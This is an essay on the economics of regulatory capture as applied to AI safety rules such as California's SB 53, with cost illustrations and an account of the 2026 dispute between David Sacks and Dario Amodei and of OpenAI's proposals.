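The accusation is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the interests of the companies they regulate. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He expected any industry with enough political power to use that power to keep out new competitors. For example, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. People now associate the idea of regulatory capture with Stigler, though his article never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

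One of his examples suggests how to test a rule without knowing anyone's motives. In the early 1930s, railroads were losing freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. A heavy truck does the same damage to a road either way, so the difference makes sense only as protection for the railroads.

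Stigler's general claim was too broad, which an essay in ProMarket lists as the first of his article's weaknesses. He allowed for exceptions himself, such as heavy taxes on whiskey. He also found that small companies have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8 percent for the largest. SB 53 also places lighter requirements on smaller developers.

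Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained how a company can profit from a rule that costs it money. If the rule raises its competitors' costs, they produce less and the market price goes up. The company gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. In their model of one dominant firm and many small rivals, the price rises by

*c* ÷ (1 + *e* ÷ ((1 − *s*) × *f*))

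Here *c* is the increase in the rivals' cost of producing one more unit, and *s* is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1 percent, customers buy *e* percent less and the rivals supply *f* percent more. Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, *e* is 1 and *f* is 2. The price then rises by half of *c*, so a rule that adds $2 to the rivals' cost per unit raises the price by $1. The dominant firm gains if the rule adds less than $1 to its own cost per unit.

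This formula does not fit a safety framework well, because writing one costs about the same whether a lab has a thousand customers or a million. Economists have traditionally applied the theory to costs that vary with output, according to Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs*. A fixed cost does not make the next customer more expensive to serve, so it helps the leading lab mainly if it leads a rival to quit or never start.

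A rule can also have both selfish and sincere supporters. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they could sell more illegal alcohol. The Baptists may still have been right about drinking, even though the bootleggers profited. But Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that uniform rules have "a false ring of fairness". Officials like uniform rules partly because they are easier to enforce.

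### A $20 million rule

Suppose a safety rule costs every developer, large or small, $20 million a year. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue for three companies.

| Annual revenue | If every developer pays | If developers below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 10% | 0% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If each company would otherwise keep 15 percent of its revenue as profit, the rule without an exemption cuts the smallest company's profit from $30 million to $10 million. It cuts the largest company's profit by less than 1 percent, from $3 billion to $2.98 billion. With the exemption, the smallest company pays nothing and gains a slight advantage over the other two.

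The exemption leaves the middle company worst off, with a burden relative to revenue 33 times the largest company's. It also penalizes growth, because a developer whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million takes on $20 million in costs for $2 million in added sales. Legislators could soften this by phasing in the duties.

Good estimates of the real costs are scarce. OpenAI said its new safeguards for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure. SB 53 mostly requires documents. If preparing them took ten employees at $500,000 each, compliance would cost $5 million a year, or 1 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold. $20 million would then be too high for SB 53 as it stands, but it could be too low for a law that also required outside testing and constant monitoring.

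### David Sacks and Dario Amodei

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups. Reid Hoffman, a partner at Greylock, which had invested in Anthropic, defended the company as "one of the good guys", according to Fortune (2025).

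Amodei answered that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that Anthropic had tens of thousands of startups as customers and would gain nothing by harming them. This second point is a good answer for startups that build products on Anthropic's models, but it does not cover a startup that wants to train a competing model.

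In August 2026, Sacks repeated the accusation on a podcast he cohosts, then warned on X against creating any AI regulator (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). He compared such a regulator to the state offices that issue driver's licenses and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval.

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow leading companies and help smaller ones. Besides the exemption in SB 53, he pointed to Anthropic's support for testing the most advanced models more rigorously than less advanced ones. He also said that Anthropic's preferred plan for pacing AI would slow the best models without constraining developers who were catching up.

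Amodei's reply describes SB 53 mostly fairly, but he was wrong to say that the law "completely" exempts companies below the threshold, because smaller frontier developers still have some reporting duties. Lawfare notes that startups dispute his account of how the thresholds protect them. A startup below the threshold could also pay indirectly if the lab whose model it uses raised prices to cover compliance costs.

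Sacks has a better case against the mandatory testing Amodei proposed in June. Amodei's outline would apply the tests above a computing threshold and mentions no exemption based on revenue. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that only rich companies such as Anthropic could afford independent testing.

A rough calculation partly supports that objection. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 35 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100s, at the chip speeds used earlier. Assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $70 million, so $20 million of tests would add almost 30 percent. The same tests would add about 2 percent to the cost of a model thirteen times as large. The Washington Examiner exaggerates, since a lab that can raise $70 million can probably raise $90 million, but the tests would still be a far greater burden for a new competitor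 than for Anthropic. Public funding would reduce this difference, as would the lighter tests Amodei wants for less advanced models.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models still in training and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web calls OpenAI the first major lab to request changes to SB 53, a law the company supported only after Newsom signed it.

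Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control systems company AI Squared, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the new requirements could create a "moat" around established companies. He said newer developers would need more safety staff and monitoring technology, but he also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar point about costs a year earlier, when it wanted fewer state rules. It wrote to Newsom that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

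When OpenAI made its request, it was already paying for stronger safeguards because of the Hugging Face intrusion. Suppose the monitoring costs it $50 million a year and it intends to continue whatever California does. A law that made a rival spend the same amount would not raise OpenAI's costs, but the rival would no longer save money by skipping the monitoring.

Supporters of SB 53 would call this a level playing field, but it would also count as raising a rival's costs under Salop and Scheffman's theory. For the public, the important question is whether the rival had been saving money by neglecting a real danger. The law would correct an unfair advantage if the rival's models could break into other companies' systems, but if they could not, the rival would be paying for protection that nobody needed.

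A Google DeepMind employee told Business Insider that only the leading labs were in a position to slow down on their own, and asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" So the law may favor the careful labs, which can afford safeguards, but it may also be needed to make their competitors slow down.

### Warnings about open-weight models

Stigler noted that producers also want the government to suppress substitutes for their products, as butter producers wanted it to suppress margarine. Open-weight models are substitutes for the closed models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Suppose a business spends $1 million a year running a free open-weight model on rented computers, and would otherwise pay $3 million a year for a closed one. If a law made the free model unavailable, a closed lab could gain a customer paying $3 million a year.

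Axios reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that closed labs stood to benefit from the scrutiny. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told the Guardian that people would need "really superior models" to defend themselves against attacks by open ones. OpenAI sells such models, so it would also benefit if people followed his advice.

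But the closed labs have not acted together. In July 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 nearly matched leading American models at a fraction of the cost, dozens of companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight AI. The signers included Google and OpenAI, along with Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, though Amodei wrote that it had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

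A law against all open-weight models, including weak ones, would resemble the Texas cargo limit for trucks that competed with trains. A law that applied the same tests to open and closed models of equal ability would be easier to defend, and Amodei has supported testing open models as they approach the frontier.

Applying the same safety test to every model could still favor closed labs. If two models can both help someone make a biological weapon, the closed one might pass because its developer can block dangerous requests, while the open one fails because users can remove its safeguards. The open model does pose a greater risk, but the closed lab would also gain commercially from the result. Losing open models would also hurt researchers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for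 doing research".

### Benefit, motive and public harm

The accusation of regulatory capture combines three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that a leading lab benefits from a rule, that it sought the rule for that reason, and that the rule is bad for the public.

Evidence from privacy law suggests that large companies can benefit from strict rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used, such as advertising and analytics companies. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, mainly to the advantage of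 Google and Facebook. The overall effect disappeared by the end of 2018 but lasted among advertising suppliers.

SB 53 should do less to concentrate the market than the GDPR, which had no general exemption for small companies. But an exemption may not protect small developers completely, because customers can still choose larger ones. Websites dropped small suppliers under the GDPR, and a bank choosing between two AI models might likewise prefer the lab that has to publish a safety framework. For now, SB 53 probably gives the leading labs little advantage over one another, since they can all afford to comply.

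Anthropic's motives are harder to establish. Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that the company needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Karpf allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. This gave Anthropic a strong reason to want protection from competitors, but doesn't show that it acted on that reason.

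The lobbying record mostly counts against the accusation. If strict rules protected leading labs, OpenAI, Google and Meta should have welcomed SB 1047, but none of them did, and Anthropic asked legislators to narrow it. A cynic could reply that a leading lab wants rules that are expensive for its rivals and cheap for itself, so it would resist a very strict law and endorse a milder one. Anthropic's behavior fits that explanation too, except for its support for exempting smaller companies, though the exemption may also have made SB 53 easier to pass.

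In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make dangerous releases harder to prevent. He concluded that Anthropic's business interests seemed to have prevailed over its safety concerns. Sacks also thinks Anthropic follows its business interests, but believes they lead it to demand too much regulation. The draft is better evidence for Hashim's view than for Sacks's.

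Neither version easily explains some of Anthropic's choices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company unilaterally committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The second claim is hard for outsiders to check. The evaluator commitment put a burden on Anthropic before any law put one on its rivals, but it also gives Anthropic a commercial reason to want them to do the same.

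A lab's reasons for wanting a rule don't determine whether the rule harms the public. The Conversable Economist (2022), an economics blog, summarizes Sam Peltzman's argument that rules can improve safety and still favor large companies. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large companies can afford it more easily than small ones. Stricter American banking rules after the financial crisis led many small banks to close. These effects don't prove that the rules did more harm than good.

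Kahn makes a similar case using restaurants. Large chains can probably follow food safety rules more cheaply than independent restaurants, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and diners are better off with the rules. This comparison somewhat understates the risk that AI regulation poses to competition, because a city with thousands of restaurants can lose a few without much effect on prices, while only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models.

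The public could still gain from a safety rule that drove a competitor out of the market. Suppose the remaining labs then raised prices by 2 percent on $100 billion in annual sales, costing customers an extra $2 billion a year. If the rule reduced the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points, the expected savings would exceed that cost. Whether people support the rule can therefore depend on how large they think the danger is, even when they agree about who profits.

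### Rules that favor the careful labs

A rule that makes labs pay for safeguards their more careful competitors already have will favor those competitors. Some critics may want this, because it rewards companies for acting responsibly before a law forces them to. But such a rule isn't neutral, and its advocates should admit this when an opponent asks who benefits.

They also need to know how large the advantage is and whether the rule has to create it. For OpenAI's monitoring proposal, an advocacy group could ask each lab what monitoring it already does, what the additional monitoring would cost and whether its models are capable enough to need it. If a smaller lab's models posed the same danger as OpenAI's, the group could support the duty and ask the state to pay part of the cost. If the smaller lab's models posed less danger, the group could ask for an exemption. Either way, the group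 would have to examine each lab before deciding whether the common rule was fair.
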